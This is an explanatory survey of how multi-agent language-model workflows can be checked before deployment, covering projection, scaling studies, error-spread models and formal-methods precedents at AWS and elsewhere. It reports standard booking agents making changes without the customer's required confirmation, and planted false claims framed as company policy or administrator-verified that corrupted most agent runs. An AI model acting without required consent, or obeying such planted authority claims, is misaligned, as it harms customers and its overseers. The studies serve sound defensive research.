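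This projection sometimes fails. Under the rules in *CAMP* (2020), a participant that neither makes a choice nor is told about it must have the same type in both branches, or at least types that begin by branching on the same participant and can be merged from there. The planner's workflow would fail this test without control messages, because the orchestrator receives its first message from the reviewer in one branch and from the executor in the other, so its two types can't be merged. The designer would have to add a message from the planner, whereas ZipperGen adds control messages automatically. Adding them by hand is more work, but it lets the designer decide which messages are worth sending.

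Session types also require the participants to be programs, so that a compiler can check each one against its type. Sikaroudi (2026) points out in *Concordat* that a language model can't be checked this way. ZipperGen avoids the problem by leaving the model out of the protocol and checking only the program around it.

In choreographic programming, the designer writes one central program, including its calculations, and a compiler produces a program for each participant. Samuelson, Hirsch and Cecchetti (2025), in *Choreographic Quick Changes*, call freedom from deadlock the standard guarantee of such languages. They also let one participant work out during the run who should do a task and tell the others, as a planner must when it chooses between coders.

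The designer of a choreography may also have to specify which participants are notified of each choice. In an example from *Choreographic Programming* (2026), an authentication service accepts or rejects a client's credentials and announces its decision to two participants. A third, which keeps a log, takes part in only one branch and doesn't need to be notified. ZipperGen's rule is convenient, but it would send some unnecessary messages because it would notify the log every time.

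Pact deals with a different problem, which is that agents with conflicting interests may have no reason to follow a protocol. The protocol's designer marks where each agent has a free choice, such as the seller's price, and declares what each agent values. The designer also identifies facts outside the agents' control, such as the quality of the book, and the parties supply their own beliefs about them. A solver can then analyse the protocol as a game.

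In the book sale, a naive buyer treats a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charges a high price for any book. Buyers that reason further ahead trust the price less. This kind of analysis could help owners decide whether their agents should take part, which a proof of deadlock freedom can't do. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet proved that their translation from protocols to games is correct.

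### Workflows that a model writes during a run

ZipperGen's guarantee also holds when a planning model writes the workflow during a run, using a list of workers and actions that the designer supplies. ZipperGen checks the text for errors, projects it into separate programs and runs them. The model only has to produce a valid description of the whole exchange, which is easier than writing several programs whose messages match in every branch.

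The model can write only a sequence of steps unless the designer permits choices and loops. The generated workflow can't read the variables of the workflow that called it, but its actions can still change things outside the workflow, such as files. The designer also supplies the workers' names, so the model can choose how they interact but can't create new ones.

Bollig, Függer and Nowak tried this on a small arithmetic task. Each model had to divide the expression (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x) among three calculators, with x equal to 2 or 3. When x is 3, the expression divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole answer as 0 in that case. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to produce a valid workflow.

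| Model | Runs valid at first attempt | Runs valid within eight attempts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 28 valid workflows ran to the end, but six returned −10 instead of 0 because they set only the division to zero. GPT-4.1 wrote valid workflows every time but made four of the six errors, so avoiding coordination failures did not ensure correct answers. Because the trial didn't include agents running without projection for comparison, it can't show how many deadlocks the method prevented.

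These models are old, and newer ones handle the language better. Bollig asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions were valid and gave the expected results. In one attempt, Codex first used a wrong name, which ZipperGen rejected. It then wrote a valid condition that checked the wrong agent's history, and only Codex's own tests exposed that mistake. Codex wrote these workflows in advance, but a planner must do much the same during a run.

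### Trials with real agents

No published trial appears to compare how often projected and ordinary agent teams deadlock. *DPBench* measured deadlocks among agents that share resources, but didn't test a projected protocol. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a compiled protocol language made agent workflows more reliable on three kinds of benchmark, including software engineering. Those benchmarks measure task performance, so they don't show whether projected teams deadlock less often.

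If ZipperGen's library is correct and its conditions hold, projected teams can't deadlock over messages, and a trial would mostly need to measure how much overhead the fixed protocol adds. Xia and colleagues' mediated agents often left objectives unfinished after a tool failed. A projected team could do the same unless the designer includes a branch for such failures.

The closest measurement of that drawback comes from a test of a single agent. Sikaroudi built Concordat, a library that offers a model only the tools its protocol allows at that moment. The agent handled airline bookings and needed an explicit "yes" from the customer before making any change. Simulated customers first refused to confirm and told the agent to proceed anyway.

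| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zero violation counts were certain in advance, because the same test for a "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The differences in tasks passed were not statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a person. Before the GPT-4.1 runs, Sikaroudi added an instruction to ask again instead, and the Concordat agent then transferred fewer customers than the standard one, though the change of model may also explain the improvement. Sikaroudi lists projection to several agents as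 future work.

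## Can error spread and task success be predicted from the structure of a design?

The checks described so far give definite answers, such as whether a design allows a deadlock. But whether a planner, two coders and a reviewer will finish more features than one agent working alone, and how far a mistake by the planner will spread, depend on what the models do. A developer can at most estimate the likelihood of these outcomes before deployment.

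To estimate such likelihoods, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models on six sets of tasks in five arrangements:

- **Single agent:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work, for up to five rounds.
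- **Decentralised:** three agents read and debate each other's work for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

One model was no longer available for two of the task sets, which left 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts, and each team as a whole had roughly the same computing budget as a single agent. That makes the comparison stricter than Anthropic's, in which the team used many more tokens.

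The table gives the average success rate of the single agent and the relative change for the best and worst team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
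| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The 80.8% gain is relative, as success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The gain on Terminal-Bench amounts to one extra task across all the models, since each model attempted only 20 tasks. Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

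Kim and colleagues attribute the two extremes to whether a task divides into parts. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. In a team, one agent handled the recipe and another the inventory, and only the third did anything necessary.

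A developer can partly judge this from a written design. If the coding team's planner can split a feature into two independent pieces, the work resembles the financial tasks. If coder B needs a function that coder A hasn't written yet, the work is more like the crafting tasks.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This figure comes from an equation they fitted to all 260 combinations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

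The paper calls this its most robust result, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The term that clearly passed the strictest test shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents, −0.236, did not pass (p = 0.105). The 0.040 estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

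The rule did fit 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set for bug fixing and command-line work, if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. The fits where the single agent scored below 45% are unsurprising, because the best of four noisy results will usually beat a low score. It is stronger evidence that none of the four teams beat the single agent in six of the seven cases where it reached 45%. The rule failed for office work, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

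Even with a reliable threshold, a developer could not judge a design without first running a single agent on the tasks to find out how often it succeeds.

### What the 87% covers

The same equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a model that used only the language model's capability. Kim and colleagues fitted the equation to four-fifths of the combinations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been the test part. If GPT-5 with a decentralised team on financial analysis was in the test part, they had usually fitted the equation to results from GPT-5 in other arrangements and from other models on the same tasks.

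The 87% therefore doesn't apply to new kinds of task. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole task set, the equation predicted success rates for that set poorly. They also don't compare the equation with the simpler rule of picking whatever arrangement worked best for other models on the same tasks. That rule might do almost as well, since teams consistently did well on financial analysis and badly on crafting.

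The structure of the team adds little to predictions of the success rate itself. An equation with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results. Adding measurements of how the agents coordinated, along with the single agent's success rate and interactions between variables, raised this to 37.3%.

### What an error amplification of 17.2 means

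Kim and colleagues report that, relative to a single agent, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less than these factors. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

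The larger figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' traces. Kim and colleagues define them as the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents, but give no formula. This definition fits badly with the independent agents, because they never communicate and have a coordination failure rate of 0% in the same paper's classification of errors. The amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success in the fitted equation (p = 0.66).

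More direct measurements do favour teams that check each other's work. Arrangements with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average, while independent agents increased them by 4.6%. Agents in centralised teams forgot an earlier fact or requirement in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Adding channels to an orchestrator's team raised coordination failures from 1.8% in the centralised arrangement to 12.4% in the hybrid one, the highest rate of any arrangement. These differences support giving the coding team a reviewer, but a developer cannot multiply an expected error rate by a factor of 17.2 or 4.4 to predict how a design will perform.

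### A threshold for spreading errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use the structure of a team more directly. They borrow a model from epidemiology to predict whether a single false claim, such as the wrong name for a software package, will spread or die out. The model uses these quantities:

- A is the connection matrix. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads what agent j writes, and 0 otherwise.
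- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in round t.
- β is the probability that an agent takes over the claim from one other agent that relies on it, in one round.
- δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round, for example because it notices the mistake.

The probability for each agent in the next round is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

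The first part covers an agent that already relied on the claim and didn't drop it. The second covers an agent that didn't rely on it and took it over from at least one of the agents it reads. While the claim is still rare, this simplifies to s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t), where I is the identity matrix. In the long run, each round multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(A), so it grows if

βρ(A) > δ

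Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In a star of five agents, a hub exchanges messages with four workers. If the hub has a weight of 2 and each worker has a weight of 1, replacing each agent's weight with the sum of the weights of the agents it reads gives the hub 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each worker 2. Every weight doubles, so the spectral radius is 2. In a complete network of five, every agent reads the other four, so starting weights of 1 all become 4 and the radius is 4.

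Suppose that the agents in both teams are equally gullible (β = 0.1) and equally good at correcting themselves (δ = 0.3). In the star, βρ(A) is 0.2, which is less than δ, so the error shrinks by 10% per round. In the complete network, βρ(A) is 0.4, which is greater than δ, so the error grows by 10% per round.

### Why the threshold fails for a pipeline

In a one-way pipeline, each agent reads only the one before it. If five agents each start with a weight of 1, the first drops to 0 after one step because it reads nobody, the second drops to 0 after two steps, and all five are at 0 after five steps. The spectral radius is 0, so the threshold predicts that no error can grow in a pipeline, whatever β and δ are.

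But errors do travel down a pipeline. If β is 0.92, and each agent reads the previous one's output once and never corrects it, the probability that a mistake by the first agent reaches the fifth is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. The threshold doesn't capture this because it describes long-run growth, which requires a loop through which an error can return and spread again. Xie and colleagues don't discuss this case, although they tested a pipeline.

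The same problem affects the coding team. The loops between the reviewer and the two coders give the team a spectral radius of √2 (about 1.41). Removing the two channels that carry the reviewer's comments would reduce the radius to 0, and the team would look perfectly safe by this measure. But the coders would lose their main chance to learn about a mistake, and a wrong specification from the planner would still reach both of them.

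The model also covers only false content, not missing messages. For those, a developer can check which routes in the graph remain when a channel breaks. One broken channel in a pipeline cuts off every later agent. In a star, it cuts off one worker. In a complete network of five agents, every pair still has other routes. The graph doesn't show whether an agent would notice that a message is missing, or whether another agent would pass it on.

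### Fitting the rates

To test the model, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword in teams of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials per design, then chose the values of β and δ that best matched the results.

| Design | Spectral radius | β | δ | βρ(A) | Threshold predicts | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | Growth | 100% |
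| Complete network | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Growth | 98.2% |
| One-way pipeline | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | Decline | 92.0% |

The fitted curves follow the observed ones closely, but each fit adjusted two rates to match only four data points. β is supposed to describe only how easily an agent accepts a claim, while the matrix describes the structure. Yet β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 between designs, so a developer who measured it in a star could not use that value to predict what would happen in a pipeline. A check before deployment would need to make that kind of prediction.

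The values of δ are also so close to zero that almost any team with a loop exceeds the threshold, so the threshold is useless for choosing between such teams. Using a codeword may make δ look lower than it would be for a false claim, since an agent has no reason to reject a codeword. But δ was no higher than 0.02 when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to attacks with actual false claims.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offer some independent evidence that agents rarely correct errors. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Because they studied only failed runs, their figures leave out errors that agents corrected in time. The structure of a team may affect how far an error spreads,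 but they traced 71 of the 95 original errors to an agent's own plans, facts or other task knowledge and only 11 to messages, delegation or shared memory.

### What the structure does predict

How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it enters. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in star-shaped teams of four agents, built in LangGraph and CrewAI. When the hub received the notice, every agent came to rely on it. When a worker received it, it reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The model correctly ranks the hub as the most dangerous entry point but does not predict the size of the difference. Its formula for early growth gives the hub only about 1.7 times a worker's influence. A developer who can check only some outputs could still use this ranking to check the planner's first.

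The wording of a false claim mattered even more than its position. A bare false claim inserted as a message rarely affected the final result in most of the settings tested. When Xie and colleagues kept the same graph but presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it corrupted 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The rate in the sixth, CrewAI, was 32% to 52%, even though CrewAI has the same star structure as LangGraph, one of the other five.

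The threshold can also raise false alarms. In one LangGraph test, a filter that checked claims before passing them on cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04. With δ at 0, the threshold still predicted growth, but the false claim spread too slowly to matter in a short run, and only 4% of agents had adopted it by the end. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

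### Changing only the coordination

Comparisons between designs often mix up the effects of coordination and information. A team with more searches and longer transcripts may do better because it has more information, even if it is badly organised. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to separate the two effects by keeping the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template the same and changing only the coordination. They let the total number of tokens vary, because some designs need more calls than others.

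The agents estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions were settled after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web. The table shows each design's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Design | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
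|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of researcher, analyst and forecaster | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Average of three independent forecasts | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with three specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate over two rounds | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the forecasts nearly agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

No design beat the market's own prices, which scored 0.152. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the questions (0.249) plus the calibration error minus the discrimination. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies, and discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't.

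Nechepurenko and Shuvalov wrote down a prediction for each design before the experiment, which makes this an unusually direct test of whether structure predicts behaviour. They count three of the five as correct, which seems generous. They rightly expected debate and forced agreement to reduce discrimination, and independent forecasts to preserve it. But they expected the orchestrator to have a low calibration error, and it had the second-highest. They also predicted that everything in the pipeline would depend on its first stage, a prediction that almost any result would fit.

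The sample is also too small to confirm the differences. On the 94 questions that every design answered successfully, none of the ten pairs differed significantly, even before correcting for the number of comparisons (the smallest p-value was 0.075). If the true differences were as large as the observed ones, an experiment of this size would detect even the clearest of them less than half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement is worse than the other designs, and about 2,500 to settle most of the remaining comparisons. The independent forecasts and the orchestrator differed so little that distinguishing them would take more than a million. These estimates assume that the observed differences are accurate, but small samples tend to exaggerate the largest ones.

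Forecasting without web search may also understate the value of coordination, because all the agents had the same information and couldn't divide up the research. The coding team's agents work on different pieces, so they have more to tell each other. Token use was much easier to predict than quality. The pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the three independent forecasts, mainly because each stage had to read what came before. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the number of turns, which averaged 7 for a single agent and 44 for a hybrid team.

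### Do the numbers hold for the next model?

Kim and colleagues tested their equation on three newer models, using the web research tasks. All three models had the same score on the capability index the equation uses, so the equation gave the same prediction for each.

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for all three | 52% | 41% | 48% | 50% | 56% |
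| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The equation always ranked the hybrid team first, but the hybrid team never performed best. It also ranked the single agent above the centralised and decentralised teams, though both teams did better than the single agent with all three models. Its predictions for the teams were off by only about 6 percentage points on average, but that is enough to change which design looks best.

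Some broader patterns held up better on new models than the equation's choices did. Kim and colleagues checked five of their general findings on each new model, and 11 of the 15 checks succeeded. For example, either centralised or decentralised teams performed best with every new model. But with both Gemini models, independent agents did slightly better than a single agent, although they had done worse on these tasks earlier.

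One team structure's advantage over another can disappear when the model is upgraded. In the baselines that Kim and colleagues used for their tests of mixed teams, GPT-5 scored 34% on the web research tasks in a centralised team and 50% in a decentralised one. With GPT-5.2, both teams scored 48%. The decentralised team scored 6 points higher with both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. With 100 tasks per arrangement, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two equally good teams, so neither the change between the GPT models nor the steady gap between the Gemini teams is certain.

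All of these language models have since been superseded, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov left tests of other models to future work. A counterexample from a model checker remains valid if a developer changes the language model, because the search covered every choice that the design allows. Estimates of β, the 45% threshold and the best arrangement need new measurements. But running two arrangements on enough tasks to tell them apart is testing the system, not predicting its behavior from the design.

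## What does software engineering show about verifying designs early?

Software engineers have checked designs for decades, usually on the grounds that a fault costs far more to fix late than early. Flandre and colleagues make the same argument. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced this claim to its origins and then tested it.

### Where the cost curve comes from

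In 1976, when programmers still used punched cards, Barry Boehm reported that software errors cost more to fix the later they are found. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* contains the curve that later writers copied. It shows the cost of a fix in large projects rising about a hundredfold before delivery. The data came from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The individual data points are not available, and for two of the companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

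Menzies and colleagues found that nearly every later citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work. A 2004 NASA report listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

Other measurements of how much harder faults are to fix late in a project vary widely. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that fixing a fault in a large project cost 137 and 117 times as much after delivery as it did early on, but they didn't provide the raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late.

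Menzies and colleagues based their own test on records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and web applications. The median project had six people and lasted two months. Developers logged their time in minutes and recorded when each fault entered the project and when they removed it. The table shows the median number of minutes per fault.

| Fault introduced in | First review | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
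|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 | Too few cases |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

A design fault took 11 minutes to fix when found at the first review and 14 minutes when found in acceptance testing, when users try the product. The only statistically significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix when found in a requirements review and 24 when found in tests of individual program units. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, times didn't rise steeply when faults were found later.

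These figures include the time spent looking for faults, because Menzies and colleagues divided the time for each review or test by the number of faults it found. That should make late fixes seem to take longer, since a long test may find only one or two faults. The lack of a steep rise is therefore fairly convincing for projects of this kind.

Delay may still make faults slower to fix. Requirements faults took about two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as at the first review, but fix times varied too much to tell whether the difference was due to chance. Menzies and colleagues were looking for a much larger effect, in which fixing a fault in one phase takes longer than in all earlier phases combined.

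All 171 projects also followed the Team Software Process, a method built around early reviews, and 44% of the faults were removed before coding began. The method may have prevented the effect the study was designed to measure. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The records also end before delivery, so they don't show what happens when a fault reaches customers. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in very large systems and in basic architectural decisions, which can be too expensive to reverse.

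For the coding team, swapping two lines in coder B's instructions takes about as long after a month of testing as on the first day. Finding the deadlock and dealing with whatever it has broken take most of the effort. An easier fix is therefore a weak reason to check a small design early. A better reason would be that the check finds faults that reviews and tests miss.

### The errors in Chord

Chord, a well-known example, is a protocol that lets many computers share a store of data without a central server. The computers form a ring, each keeping pointers to others, and the protocol has to repair the ring as computers join, leave or fail. The paper that introduced Chord listed "provable correctness" among the protocol's distinguishing features and later won an award for lasting influence.

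Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, described the protocol in Alloy, a language for small formal models, and had a program search the model for violations. *It Takes a Village* (2025) recounts that the protocol was incorrect under its designers' own assumptions. They had claimed seven invariants, properties that hold in every state the system can reach, but none of them held.

According to *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), finding the errors in the original Chord protocol by modelling it and checking its claims "was not difficult", but refining the design and proving it correct was difficult. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) gave the first correct specification of Chord's operations, with two proofs. One is fully automatic but covers only networks up to a certain size. The other covers networks of any size, but it is informal, so people have to check the reasoning.

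Agent designs have the same asymmetry. If the planner can start any number of coders, whoever verifies the design must either find an argument that holds for every number of coders, as Zave did for Chord, or limit how many the planner may start.

### Model checking at Amazon

Zave's discovery persuaded an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that such methods might work on real systems. He found Alloy too limited for Amazon's data structures and turned to TLA+, the language that TraceFix uses. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes the results.

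The first big success was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed its copying mechanism had already tested the code with lost, repeated and reordered messages and run long stress tests. He had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps, and neither the reviews nor the tests had revealed the bug.

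The table lists the systems for which Newcombe and colleagues give details.

| System | Part checked | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 (file storage) | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Copying data and tracking group members | 939 | 3 bugs |
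| EBS (virtual disks) | Managing volumes | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager | Data structure shared without locks | 223 | No bugs found, but one missed |
| Lock manager | Copying data and changing the set of machines | 318 | 1 bug |

That makes ten bugs in six designs, not counting the ones in proposed changes. The checker didn't find the bug in the lock manager because it was a liveness bug, and the engineers had checked only safety. TraceFix has the same gap, since it doesn't check for livelock.

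A later version of the article, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), describes a case that comes close to a comparison with testing. One bug had passed several design and code reviews and surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer then spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying the algorithm, and the checker found the bug in seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but the checker found another sequence of steps that triggered the bug despite it. A stronger fix passed the check. The comparison somewhat overstates the checker's advantage, because the engineer knew the algorithm contained a bug and may have known which details to include in the specification.

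In another case, two engineers independently specified the same algorithm in quite different styles, and both found the same critical bug. This suggests that finding such bugs doesn't depend on happening to choose the right style of specification.

The specifications remained useful after the first check. When the DynamoDB engineer later added a feature for moving data between data centres, he extended the existing specification, and the checker found a bug in the new design. Developers who often add agents or change agents' roles could benefit in the same way if they keep the written design up to date.

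#### What it cost

In these early accounts, engineers at every level of experience got useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks, some by studying in the evenings and at weekends. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) reports that as more teams took up formal methods, many engineers struggled to become productive with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than ordinary code. The first users were probably unusually motivated. TLA+ still spread, and Amazon Web Services (2023) presented a search of Amazon's code that found more than 100 TLA+ models.

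Many teams at AWS now use P, a language for describing a design as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when they changed the storage service so that a reader always gets the latest version of a file, and it exposed several design bugs early in the project. AWS has also used formal models to make systems faster. Engineers used P and TLA+ to model how the Aurora database confirms a transaction, which helped them cut the process from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without weakening its safety guarantees.

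Neither article reports the total hours AWS has spent on specifications or the number of bugs found in comparable systems without them. Lamport's page *Industrial Use of TLA+* includes a rough comparison from Intel. Engineers there verified part of a processor design before writing the detailed hardware description, and that description had the fewest bugs per line even though the unit was new. But other differences between the units or the teams could explain the low bug rate.

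#### A failure without a logical error

AWS engineers also describe a kind of failure that model checking doesn't predict. When a server slows down briefly, its clients stop waiting and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. The system has then stopped working for customers, even though no process is deadlocked and the system may still be making progress. It may not recover until someone reduces the load well below normal.

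An agent team could fail in the same way. If the test server slows down and every coder responds by restarting its tests, the queue grows even though the locks and messages work as designed. TLC would miss this problem because it checks which steps can happen, not how long they take. AWS uses simulations to look for such problems, but the tools are still at an early stage.

### Faults in business process diagrams

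The closest precedent for checking agent workflows is checking business process diagrams, which companies draw to show how they handle tasks such as loan applications. Like graphs in LangGraph or AutoGen, these diagrams contain steps, choices, parallel paths and points where paths meet. Researchers have measured error rates by running automatic checkers on large collections of diagrams drawn by practitioners.

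Most of this work concerns event-driven process chains, a type of diagram with three kinds of connector. Each kind can split a path or join several paths:

| Connector | As a split | As a join |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Starts every path | Waits for every path |
| XOR | Starts exactly one path | Passes on whatever arrives |
| OR | Starts one or more paths | Waits for every path that is active |

Faults arise when a split and a later join don't match. If the coding team's planner gives a small request to only one coder (an XOR split) but the reviewer waits for work from both (an AND join), the reviewer waits forever. If the planner gives work to both coders (an AND split) and the reviewer starts whenever a piece arrives (an XOR join), the reviewer runs twice and may approve the feature before the second piece exists.

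#### One collection, two error rates

The best-studied collection is the SAP reference model, a blueprint that SAP offered to firms installing its business software. In *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model*, Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) checked its 604 process diagrams and found errors in at least 34 (5.6%). In one of these, a diagram for creating quality certificates, an AND split led to an XOR join.

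The check used a lenient rule called relaxed soundness, which requires only that every step appear in at least one run that finishes properly. Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues chose it because people often draw how a process should normally go and leave out the exceptions. They describe their count as a lower bound.

Mendling, Neumann and van der Aalst, in *Understanding the Occurrence of Errors in Process Models based on Metrics*, applied a stricter rule to the same collection, requiring that a process be able to finish properly from every state it can reach. Of the 604 diagrams, 126 (20.9%) failed. Because the diagrams were the same, the choice of rule accounts for most of the nearly fourfold difference, though the two analyses also used different tools.

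The stricter rule suits agents better because agents do run into exceptional cases. In Xia and colleagues' paired test, the faulty designs did the most harm when tool calls failed, and designers leave out such events when they draw only the expected course.

The second analysis also covered three other collections:

| Collection | Diagrams | With errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP reference model | 604 | 126 | 20.9% |
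| German service company project | 381 | 37 | 9.7% |
| Austrian finance project | 935 | 31 | 3.3% |
| Three consulting companies | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
| Total | 2,003 | 215 | 10.7% |

Size explains part of the variation. Diagrams with errors averaged 43 elements, compared with 18 for those without. More than half of the diagrams with over 48 elements had errors. Similarly, TraceFix's designs needed far more repairs for hard tasks than for easy ones.

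Structure seems to matter too. The finance diagrams had the lowest error rate and were also the most structured, meaning their splits and joins mostly nested like pairs of brackets. ZipperGen requires this kind of nesting for choices and loops. The comparison fits the idea behind such languages, but it doesn't prove that nesting reduces errors, because the finance project may have had other advantages, such as simpler processes.

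#### Can size replace the check?

Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues also tried to use simple counts of elements to predict which SAP diagrams contained errors. A formula with five such counts classified 95% of the diagrams correctly, but always guessing "no error" would have done almost as well, because 94.4% of the diagrams had no detected error. The formula identified only 5 of the 34 faulty diagrams.

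The full check is so fast that developers have little need to decide which designs to examine first, though counting elements could help them do so. *Analysis on Demand* compared three checking techniques on 735 industrial diagrams from financial services, telecommunications and other fields. The check took a few milliseconds per diagram, fast enough to run while someone is still drawing.

To reach such speeds, checkers have to limit the work they do. In one SAP diagram with 22 end points, a naive translation would have produced about four million transitions for the final OR join alone, because any combination of the end points could be active. Checkers avoid much of this work by first simplifying the parts of a diagram that can't contain an error. In the four collections, simplification was enough for all but 156 of the 2,003 diagrams, which needed a search through their states.

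Some of the most common mistakes can be found without a search. *An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* found that the most frequent errors of form were nodes with missing connections and tasks with several incoming or outgoing edges. The missing connections resemble those that Agentproof looks for in agent workflows.

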